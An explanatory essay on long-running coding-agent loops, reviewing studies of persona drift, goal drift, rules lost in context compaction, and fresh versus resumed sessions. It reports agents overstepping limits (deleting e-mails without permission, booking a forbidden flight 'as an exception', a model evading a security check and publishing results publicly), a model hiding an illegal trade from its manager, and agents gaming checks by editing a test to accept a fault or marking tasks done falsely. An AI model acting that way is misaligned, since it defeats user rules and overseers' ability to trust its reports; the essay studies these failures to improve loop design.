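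Gumaan found that deleting the failed call and letting the model try again from a clean context led to 2.6 times as many exact repetitions as leaving the call in place, with no change in how many tasks succeeded. His small models always chose their most likely output, so the same text produced the same mistake. Coding agents usually choose with some randomness, and the files change between rounds, so they are less likely to repeat a failed call exactly, even if they settle on the same diagnosis.

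Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure should differ from the context before it but shouldn't contain the failed action. For the date test, the harness could start round two with an empty conversation and one line: "Changing the time-zone setup left the result at 30 January." That line rules out more than the failed edit would and gives the agent no faulty code to copy.

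## Whether aims, rules and conduct shift over a long run

A long run of failures can affect an agent's goal, how well it follows rules, and its manner, as well as its next repair. In the date example, the programmer set a goal (make the date test pass) and a standing rule (break nothing else). The agent's manner includes how cautiously it words its answers and whether it keeps to the format the user asked for. All three can drift separately, so an agent could pursue the right goal but ignore the rule, or respect both but become more talkative.

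### The assistant's manner

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in models' manner over 57 real sessions, most of them software work in Claude Code or Codex. They copied the context at chosen points in a session and added a question unrelated to the work, such as which programming language the model liked best. They discarded each copy after recording the answer, so no question could influence a later one. They also asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure, so that only the content of the session differed.

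Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant the developer trained). The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. In one case, the tested model said after the filler that it had no preferences, which scored 3. After the real session it chose Python, which scored 0.

The main comparison tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. Nearly all the models were tested at 12 points in the session. Seventeen had an average gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Neither the model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

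Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measured point and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction didn't remove it, since the average gap changed by only 0.03 points across 169 compactions. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agent work in general. If so, restarting would restore the original manner only briefly, because each new round soon fills with the same kind of material.

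The size of the shift is uncertain. The average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions was 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero. Counts of features such as hedging phrases and line breaks, which don't require a judge, did show a shift. But in the 23-model comparison, every model was reading a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the shift may be imitation of Claude.

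Ding and colleagues mostly reversed the shift by placing one scripted exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then shows it how to answer a request with a single command and no commentary. Nearly every model's score rose almost to the maximum, but the reminder practically gives the model the answer to a question about its preferences, which makes the result less impressive. The exchange also improved compliance with other output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange that didn't mention identity worked just as well.

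For most overnight loops, a change in the agent's manner is harmless. But it could break a script that reads the agent's output, because some Claude models started adding commentary when told to print only a command. The agent's next tool call was more accurate with the real transcript than with an unrelated one, probably because the real one contained the file paths and error messages the agent needed. That gain was less certain when the researchers counted missing calls as failures. Even so, restarting a session just to restore the agent's manner wouldn't be worth losing the transcript.

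### Goals under pressure

A change of goal would do far more damage. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, they set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder e-mails that pushed for the other goal but never instructed it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a score of 0.2.

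When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences that called this the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly for every model, and anyone writing a loop's prompt can easily take the same precaution.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then notice when the fund had reached a certain size and switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after pursuing the temporary goal for more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps.

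When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so length alone didn't explain it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose as the strings accumulated. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

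*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models. Each model then continued for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 did so when the transcript included a 32-step temporary goal.

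In that last test, most of the models that fell short invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. Similarly, a coding agent could write good repairs of its own but leave an earlier round's time-zone edit in place. The experiment gave the models the holdings and the transcript together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own transcripts. After a model had spent 15 steps seeking profit, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude with reasoning switched reliably. So a programmer who edits the instructions of a persistent session can't assume every model will follow the new version. A new session at least contains no examples of the old goal.

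The inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order. Both simulations also gave the agent two opposing goals and, in most tests, kept pushing it towards the wrong one. The date example doesn't push the agent towards a different goal, and the agent sees the right one again each time the failing test runs. In loops like that, losing a rule is probably a bigger risk than losing the goal.

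### Rules that disappear in a summary

After a report that an agent had deleted a user's e-mails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which e-mails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted e-mails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait. In one, it had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

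*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Seven models received a rule, such as never sending e-mail outside the company, then some routine work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None broke it with the full history in context, but they did in 30 per cent of trials after compaction. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, the models broke the rule in none of the sessions where the summary had kept it and in 40 per cent of those where it hadn't. Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60 per cent of trials when the rule was left out and in none when it was put back.

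The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of trials when working from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when working from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30 per cent is probably too high for an ordinary harness. When he raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 per cent.

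Longer jobs with stronger models show a similar loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write original code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had explicitly told the agent to keep constraints. The choice of model again made a large difference, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

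The agents' scores barely reflected the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came early or late, because they could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files. An overnight loop whose evaluator checks only the finished program could therefore lose a rule and still report success.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of the instructions. It lost only 6.2 per cent of those about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept just 17 per cent of the rules on average. Those tests mostly used smaller open models and inserted the rules into long histories of other work, so the 81 per cent is the better guide to a commercial coding agent. Even at that rate, summaries would lose something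 important on many overnight runs.

Keeping the whole transcript doesn't fully protect a rule either. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models over 4,416 trials. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 per cent. Gamage argues that obeying a requirement leaves examples in the transcript for later turns to follow, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves none. If so, the agent in the date example would keep writing in NOTES.md because it had done so before, but might stop taking care not to break the reminder e-mail.

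### Where a loop can keep its rules

Storing rules where the summariser can't alter them is part of the remedy. In Chen's tests, compaction did no harm when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. Automatically reinserting the rule after each compaction added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's rules and add them to every summary, which preserved more than 90 per cent of the rules.

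The shell loop does something similar, since every round begins with the full text of PROMPT.md. Anthropic's plugin also resends the original prompt each round, so in both designs a rule in the prompt returns every round and can disappear only during one. Claude Code's goal mode sends the completion condition to the second model after every turn, so a rule in that condition is checked regularly. The rules most at risk are those the agent finds while working, such as a warning in a file it opened three hours ago.

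Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the first message after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction not to act, but the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions. Agents also break rules that are still in their context. In the program-building task, cheating began before the first compaction, so the omission of rules from the summary can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead explain the omission, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to put it in a summary.

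### From an obstacle to an exception

An agent that still has the rule in its context may find a reason not to apply it. In the date loop, this could happen in four steps:

1. An obstacle. Every repair the agent tries makes the reminder e-mail go out at the wrong hour, which breaks the rule against breaking anything else.
2. An excuse. The agent decides that the e-mail's timing depends on the test machine and isn't a real fault.
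3. An exception. It keeps the repair and writes in NOTES.md that a change in the e-mail's timing is acceptable in this case.
4. A policy. A later round reads the note, breaks the timing of an invoice as well, and treats that as acceptable for the same reason.

Researchers have observed the first three steps within single runs. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an AI travel agent with an urgent goal of getting the user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. and a strict rule against flying. The agent found that the fastest train route would arrive five hours late. It retried, checked alternatives and confirmed that no permitted route would work. It then reasoned that, given the urgency, it must "book a flight as an exception".

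*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which the agent meets repeated obstacles and then treats a strict rule as a negotiable guideline. Without any mention of urgency, the agent responded to the same dead end by refusing and explaining that no permitted route existed. The two papers describe the pattern in such similar words that they are better counted as one observation than as independent confirmation. Even so, the contrast is useful when writing a prompt for an overnight loop, because urgent wording may make a blocked agent less likely to stop and report the problem.

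An agent that breaks a rule may well give its excuse openly. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents in simulated purchasing work openly justified their violations. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, GPT-4 instead made an illegal trade and hid its reasons from its manager. Open excuses are easier for a reviewer to catch, but in an unattended loop the next reader is usually the agent itself.

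In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented constraint. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate across four models from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. The rate stayed high when the user said nothing, agreed with everything, or told the agent that they trusted it. It fell to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

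Every task forced a choice between finishing and obeying, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary overnight run would produce. But an unattended loop also has the two features that caused the harm, since nobody is there to question the agent and the loop keeps sending it back to work. The loop can reduce the pressure by accepting "blocked" as a valid end state, as Macedo's list does.

None of these studies shows the fourth step, in which a later round treats the exception as policy. The closest evidence is that models in the investment simulation continued another agent's drift, but they inherited a pattern of behaviour rather than a stated excuse. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a well-known human parallel from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which an organisation comes to see an unsafe practice as normal after repeating it many times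 without disaster. In a loop, a date test that passed after each breach could have a similar effect, but an agent may behave differently from people and institutions.

The missing test would be easy to run. A researcher could let the travel agent make its exception, then give it a second trip for which a suitable train exists. One group of agents would receive the old transcript, another only the notes, and a third neither. If the first two groups booked more flights than the third, they would be treating the exception as a policy. Comparing the first two groups with each other would show whether restarting with only the notes helps.

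### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes violations outside a simulation, by a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The company was testing it internally with a limited group. In one case, the model's instructions were to post results only on an internal channel, but it got around restrictions on outside access and published them in a public code repository. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check.

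Both cases include an obstacle and a breach, but the account doesn't describe an excuse that became policy in later work. In the first case, the user's rule also conflicted from the start with the benchmark's instructions, which called for entrants to publish their results in that repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions over the user's, which is different from forgetting the user's rule.

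OpenAI mainly blames persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction, while this one kept trying, and in the first case it found a way through after about an hour. The company says its models were also "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long unbroken runs), and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. This fits the evidence that models follow rules less reliably as context accumulates. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't compare the same task with and without a long history, so its account doesn't show that accumulated context caused these incidents. A persistent model could have kept looking for a way around the restriction even if it had restarted from a file every hour.

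OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. Besides the memory training, it built tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each action may look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session until the user has reviewed the session. In replays of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It has since restored limited access and reports no serious breaches in the weeks after.

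## Fresh and resumed sessions compared on the same work

Most of the experiments so far isolate one effect of context, such as a wrong draft or a lost rule. Someone choosing a loop design needs to know how these effects add up over hours of real work, and whether the benefits of keeping the transcript outweigh them. Two studies from 2026 come closest to measuring this. One compared resumed and fresh sessions on the same unfinished code, and the other ran four well-known loops on a large set of programming tasks.

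### Splitting a run after eight hours

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) mainly studied why an agent that delegates work to helper agents sometimes builds better programs than an agent working alone. Each helper starts with an empty conversation, so the researchers tested whether a fresh context would be enough to improve a single agent.

The agent received a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and had to write a new program that behaved identically. It could run the original on any input and compare the results. It couldn't see the tests that would score its work, so it had to decide what to check. The three programs were delta, which shows the differences between files; lightningcss, which shortens web style sheets; and solar, which compiles Solidity code.

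Each run began as a persistent-session loop in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped, the harness prompted it with the time left and an instruction to keep looking for differences from the original program. After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, Lyu and colleagues continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent resumed the old conversation with automatic compaction. In the other, which they call a chain of fresh sessions, the agent started an empty conversation on the same files, and the harness cleared that conversation every three hours. The agent kept its transcript between stops within each three-hour session, so the chain restarted much less often than a shell loop does.

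Fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. If the two designs were equally good and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 64. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because each program appears twice.

In five of the six, the early lead was only about half a percentage point on the hidden tests. The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the fresh sessions led by 3.5 points after an hour and the resumed session gained almost nothing in the next twelve hours. The code passed 81.8 per cent of the tests when the run split. At a total cost of $153, the two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7 and 89.3 per cent, while the resumed session had reached 82.5 per cent.

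The results for the chains with GPT-5.6 Sol were more modest:

| Program | Hidden tests | Passing at the split | Passing after 12 more hours, two chains | Cost of each chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 949 | 74.7% | 77.3%, 79.2% | $220, $196 |
| lightningcss | 2,828 | 75.7% | 80.7%, 81.6% | $142, $174 |
| solar | 1,978 | 66.4% | 71.1%, 72.0% | $195, $158 |

One of the solar chains lost ground in its first session before recovering in the second, so a restart isn't always an immediate improvement.

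Lyu and colleagues describe the final scores of fresh and resumed sessions as close in every comparison except delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. They judge closeness partly by the difference between complete runs of the same design, which averages about seven points. That standard may be too generous, because runs that start from the same code seem to vary less. The two chains for each program finished within two points of each other.

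The appendix also reports that the original GPT-5.6 Sol sessions, when left running for about eight more hours, gained 0.4 points on delta and 1.5 on lightningcss. In their first nine hours, the chains gained at least 2 points on delta and at least 4 on lightningcss. Restarting may therefore have had a lasting benefit on these programs too, but each program had only one original session for comparison.

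Restarting didn't consistently cost more per hour. The original GPT-5.6 Sol sessions cost $260 for 20 hours on delta (about $13 an hour), $435 for 18.2 hours on lightningcss (about $24) and $128 for 8.4 hours on solar (about $15). The chains averaged about $17, $13 and $15 an hour, respectively. The comparison is rough because the original sessions include the early hours, when the agent wrote most of the program.

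The researchers also gave the same code to a new agent with helpers. It improved the program sooner than the chain did but cost 1.3 to 5 times as much. At equal cost, the helpers gave no clear advantage. Once work has slowed down, a developer can apparently get much of the benefit of helpers just by clearing one agent's conversation.

### An hour of syntax highlighting

The resumed session on delta did so badly because it kept checking something that already worked. After 8.2 hours, most of the agent's own checks matched the original program, and the only open item in its context was the colours delta uses to highlight code in many programming languages. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original replayed saved highlighting output. The agent changed seven functions, almost all in the highlighter, and passed no additional hidden tests. Of the 173 tests it was failing, only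 one concerned language highlighting.

The two fresh sessions began by reading the implementation notes and the manual, then wrote new scripts to compare delta's options, layouts and styles. In their first hour they checked 37 and 22 features, while the resumed session checked 6. The fresh sessions also passed 19 and 48 more tests. One command for displaying colour themes accounted for a cluster of 19 tests.

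This is a different problem from contextual drag. The agent was repeating a kind of check that had been useful earlier, not a failed solution, and it had no test result showing that the remaining faults were elsewhere.

The session had started to narrow before it compacted its context, which happened two and a half minutes after the split. In the three hours before the split, 34 of its 83 comparisons (41 per cent) were about highlighting. That share rose to 95 per cent in the hour after the split, so compaction may have made the narrowing worse, but one resumed run isn't enough to tell.

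GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on the same program in a similar way. Six hours into the original run, its output matched the real delta on all 34 examples that came with the task. With no examples left to fix, the agent began inventing inputs, and later wrote a generator that produced 500 random cases in eight made-up languages. In the last six hours, 79 per cent of its edit-and-test cycles were on invented inputs, up from 0.3 per cent in the first six. Each cycle raised the number of hidden tests passed by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.69 earlier.

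That session compacted its context 15 times, and every summary included an exact pointer to the generated case the agent was working on. The summaries accurately preserved a poor choice of what to work on next, so more detailed ones wouldn't have helped. This differs from the failure Huntley worries about, in which compaction loses the specification.

Lyu and colleagues compare starting a fresh session to restarting a search at random so that it doesn't stay stuck near one mediocre answer. They say it is still an open question why a fresh context helps. The delta case suggests it may help because a new agent has to survey the program before working on it, and so finds faults that the old agent had stopped looking for. That would also explain why the advantage shrinks with time, since the new agent eventually settles on its own list of things to fix.

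An agent whose score has stalled can sometimes improve again without a restart. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on delta, where its score stayed at 74.8 per cent for almost five hours. The model then tried to stop, the harness prompted it to continue, and a three-line fix to a label raised the score by 3.6 points. The researchers didn't try fresh sessions with Opus 5.5, so the evidence that restarting helps comes only from Codex and two GPT models.

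### Problems that a restart didn't fix

A new session still has to work with the old code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent had written all 7,728 lines of its version of delta in one file. An agent with helpers, starting from scratch, split its version into 22 files. At equal cost, every single-agent run on delta ended 5.5 to 8.7 points below the version with helpers, whether the agent resumed its conversation or started a new one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the structure of inherited code may limit what fresh sessions can achieve. They didn't test this by giving one agent the same program in both forms, and the two versions differed in other ways.

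The experiment also had a problem with handoffs. Building the new program overwrote the original program, which the agent was supposed to imitate, in the working folder. The first agent had saved a spare copy elsewhere, but the researchers passed on only the working folder. In 4 of 11 handovers, the new session's first build destroyed its only copy of the original. The researchers restored the spare copy and repeated those runs, which was reasonable for a test of context. In an unattended loop that moves each session to a new machine, nobody would be there to restore it, so the published results reflect better handoffs than some loops would provide.

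Better feedback may improve results more than either design. In a separate test on the Python library sqlparse, the researchers compared a single agent with an agent that had helpers. Without access to any of the scoring tests, the single agent averaged 71.5 per cent and the one with helpers 82.0. When both could run 93 of the tests, the single agent scored 86.7 per cent on the remaining hidden tests, and the two runs with helpers scored 86.1 and 87.0. This fits the view that outside checks matter more than memory. However, none of these runs compared a fresh session with a resumed one, so we can only guess that visible tests would also have helped the agent that spent its time on highlighting.

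The date example has such a test from the start, which would keep the agent focused on the due date. The delta results are therefore better evidence about loops that build a large program than about loops that fix a single bug.

### Four loops on LoopsBench

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete loops, including one modelled on Huntley's. The benchmark has 112 tasks: 57 university programming assignments, 29 sequences of changes from open-source projects, and 26 series in which each step implements research that builds on earlier research. Every task consists of units that depend on one another. An agent resolves a task only if every test passes at the end, so it fails if it breaks an early unit while working on a later one.

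The four loops were the fresh-context Ralph loop, the persistent goal modes of Codex and Claude Code, and Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which a coordinating agent gives parts of the job to workers with their own, narrower contexts.

| Loop | Model | Tasks resolved | Share resolved | Context segments per run | Regression events per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 102 | 7.84% | 13.24 | 0.17 |
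| Claude Code goal mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 of 102 | 17.65% | 34.69 | 0.13 |
| Codex goal mode | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 102 | 20.59% | 32.76 | 0.34 |
| Dynamic workflows | Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 of 112 | 24.11% | 97.96 | 0.36 |

A new context segment begins at each restart and each compaction. A regression event is a checkpoint where at least one previously passing test fails.

The worse results for fresh contexts in the table may have other causes. Each loop used a different model, as the run names in the appendix show, and the dynamic workflows attempted ten more tasks than the others. Li and colleagues say this is "not a model controlled causal comparison". The gap between the two goal modes is also only three tasks, which could easily be chance.

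The highest-scoring loop, dynamic workflows, doesn't fit the idea that one long session is best either, because it divides the job among many short contexts. Its count of 97.96 segments includes the workers' contexts. But the benchmark's records don't cover every worker's actions, so it is hard to tell whether the narrow contexts helped or the newer model and parallel work did.

The Ralph result looks stranger when compared with the researchers' runs of the same model, Opus 4.7, in ordinary Claude Code on all 112 tasks. The model resolved 16.96 per cent of them without outside continuation and 25.00 per cent when the benchmark's outer loop sent it back to finish the remaining work. Like Ralph, this loop keeps the files and starts a new session each time. It allows three rounds by default.

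The ten missing tasks can't explain the difference. The ordinary setup's score of 25.00 per cent is 28 tasks out of 112. Assuming that the 102 tasks in the Ralph run came from the same 112, then even if the ordinary setup resolved all ten of the missing tasks, it also resolved 18 of the 102, compared with 8 for the Ralph loop. Something else about the Ralph run must have lowered its score, such as its prompt, tools, time limit or the way it chose its next piece of work.

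The software around a model can have an effect that large. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in six harnesses with outside continuation, the share of tasks resolved ranged from 7.14 per cent in the simplest to 18.75 per cent in Codex. The Ralph loop's score is near the bottom of that range and the goal modes' scores are near the top, so the harness alone could account for most of the gap.

The rise from 16.96 to 25.00 per cent shows only that a loop that restarts can make useful progress on work its first session left unfinished. It doesn't prove that fresh sessions work better either, because the restarted runs had extra chances to finish the job and the researchers didn't give the same chances to an agent that kept its conversation.

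Restarting the whole task helped much less. Opus 4.7 resolved 26.79 per cent of tasks at least once in three complete attempts, up from 25.00 per cent with one. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, three attempts would have resolved about 58 per cent. As in Yang's data, some tasks were probably beyond the model on every attempt. Continuing from the unfinished code seems more useful here than starting over.

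All four loops, including the Ralph loop, broke some units they had already completed, although Lyu and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that agents in resumed sessions do this. The Ralph loop had 0.17 regression events per run, compared with 0.34 for Codex and 0.13 for Claude Code's goal mode. These rates are hard to compare because an agent that completes few units has less to break. The agents also didn't receive the checkpoint results, so they might not have known about a regression unless they happened to rerun the right test.

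### Planned and accidental restarts

Two other research teams changed how their agents restarted and reached opposite conclusions, though neither reports a measured comparison. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that, in some runs, operated for tens of hours with no particular task. With compaction alone, it became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The researchers found that resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read.

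*ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, had to keep them from starting over. After repeated internal failures, Codex sometimes started a new conversation without reporting an error, which the paper calls "catastrophic context loss". A separate program detected the new conversation, shut Codex down and resumed the old one. When a Claude Code session broke off, the new session's prompt included up to 140,000 characters of the old transcript.

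These accounts are compatible, because the hourly resets came with a warning and up-to-date notes, while the Codex restarts interrupted the work without giving the agent a chance to write anything down. A persistent-session loop could limit the damage from such accidents by having the agent update its notes as it works, so that a crash loses only the last few steps.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

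Fresh sessions did better than resumed ones in the work by Lyu and colleagues, but the Ralph loop, the best-known fresh-context loop, came last on LoopsBench. The first result is better evidence about memory, because both sessions used the same model and started from the same code. On LoopsBench, the loop and the model changed together, and the extra results for Opus 4.7 suggest that restarting wasn't the reason the Ralph loop did poorly.

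The studies also measured different things. On delta, a session that passed another 48 tests made obvious progress, even though the program still had many faults. On LoopsBench, the same improvement would raise the share of tasks resolved only if it removed a task's last failure. A design that speeds up progress in the middle of a job could therefore look good on delta and make no difference on LoopsBench.

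The timing of the restart matters too. Lyu and colleagues restarted agents after many hours, at a point they chose because progress was slow. An agent that is doing well has more to lose from a restart, since its transcript contains plans it is still carrying out. Their results support clearing the conversation when a loop stalls, as they advise, but are much weaker evidence for clearing it after every round, as Huntley does.

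Luck can also look like an effect when an experiment begins at a low point, because a session that has just had a slow few hours may speed up anyway. The resumed sessions are the right control for this, since they started from the same low point, but there was only one resumed session on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What a controlled test would need

A better experiment would save a loop's files and transcript at several points, including some where work was going well, and continue from each point with four groups of agents. The first would keep the transcript, the second would get a compaction summary, the third would have only the notes and code, and the fourth only the code. Comparing the first and third groups would show what the transcript adds to the notes. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether the notes help or just pass on the last agent's mistakes.

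Everything else would have to stay the same: the model, the harness and its version, the tools, the prompt, the tests the agent can see, and the total budget in money and time. The remaining time stated in the prompt must also match. With an apparent limit of four hours, Opus 5.5 usually first tried to stop just before time ran out. With eight hours, it continued for nearly twice as long. An agent starting a new three-hour session may plan its work differently from one in the middle of a twenty-hour run, even if their contexts are otherwise equally useful.

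Starting from saved code would also keep the number of runs manageable. The pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol chains finished an average of 1.2 points apart. If that is typical, about three runs of each design would be enough to detect a two-point difference on one program, using a threshold of two standard errors. Detecting a lasting half-point difference would take nearly 40 runs of each design. At the chains' average cost of about $180, that comes to nearly $7,000 per design for each program, so small effects may go unmeasured for some time.

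## How a wrong assumption survives a restart

Even an agent that receives only the code from an earlier session inherits that session's decisions. If the date loop starts every round with an empty conversation, the mistaken idea about time zones can still reach later rounds through a note that states it as fact, a task marked as done, a test that now accepts the wrong date, or new code that depends on it. A passing test is more misleading than a note because it looks like evidence rather than somebody's claim.

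### A guess in the notes

In three sentences in NOTES.md, the agent blamed the time-zone setup and the test machine, and ruled out the parser. It left out its reasons for doubt, such as the 15 January result and the edit that changed nothing, so the agent in round two may trust the diagnosis more than the first agent had reason to.

Suppose the evidence at the end of round one justified only 30 per cent confidence in the time-zone theory. If nine out of ten notes in this project have been right, a reader with only the note to go on would reasonably be 90 per cent confident, three times as much as before, without any new evidence. In round two, the agent then makes another time-zone edit and notes that a second repair is in progress. In round three, it finds two entries that agree, although both are based on the same guess.

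These percentages are invented, and the evidence for the argument is indirect. Brown and colleagues found that confident claims of fact swayed the judges they tested. The models in *Contextual Drag* saw each wrong draft in an otherwise empty conversation, much as a new agent sees an old note, so that experiment is evidence against bad handoffs as much as against long transcripts.

Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own earlier turns, and a restart removes this one source of bias. The new agent is probably less inclined to defend the diagnosis, but it also has less information it could use to reject it.

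Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, includes a sample progress note with a similar weakness. The note's first entry is "Fixed authentication token validation", with no test result or command to support it. The guide pairs the note with a separate file of test results and advises developers to have each new session run a basic integration test before adding features. That test has a good chance of catching a false entry if it covers the work the entry describes.

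### A task marked as done

A note about a fault may lead the next agent to look at it, but marking the task as done steers later agents away from it. In round three of the date loop, the agent could accept that the test machine is to blame, tick "fix due dates" on the task list and move on. Agents in later rounds choose from the unfinished tasks, so they have no reason to open the parser.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a related failure. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", failed to build a production-quality website. Late in a project, a new session would see that earlier sessions had built some features and declare the job done. The agent can draw this wrong conclusion from working code, even if no earlier session left a false note.

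In another common failure, an agent ran out of context halfway through a feature and left no explanation. The next agent had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic program working again. A third-party summary with the same title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end.

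Anthropic's remedy was the harness that it later replaced with continuous sessions. The first session wrote a detailed list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai clone, with steps for testing each one. Every feature started out marked as failing, which makes an interrupted session less harmful. If the agent finishes a feature but stops before updating the list, the feature still counts as failing, and the next session wastes some time checking it. Without a list, later sessions might never notice that a feature is missing.

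The team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown. AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, points out that JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits. JSON doesn't prevent false edits either, since the coding agent itself changes entries from failing to passing. Anthropic's account is good evidence that agents stop too early, but it doesn't show well how much the list helps, because it gives no failure rates with and without the list.

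In another talk that AI Engineer wrote up in 2026, Dotta recommends replacing the yes-or-no flag with a record that includes the claim's scope, the evidence, the verifier and the remaining risk. The advice is untested, but it would help in the date example. An agent would have to leave the evidence field blank or invent evidence, and a script could refuse to close any task with a blank field.

### A test that approves the fault

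Suppose that in round four the agent runs all the tests and only the date test fails. It has read that the test machine is to blame, so it changes the expected date from 31 January to 30 January. The test passes, the stop condition is met, and the programmer finds a successful run in the morning.

If a later agent makes the correct repair by raising the parser's cap to 31 days, the program returns 31 January and the altered test fails. The failure looks like a regression, and an agent told to break nothing would probably undo the repair. The fault can then survive even if every note about time zones has disappeared.

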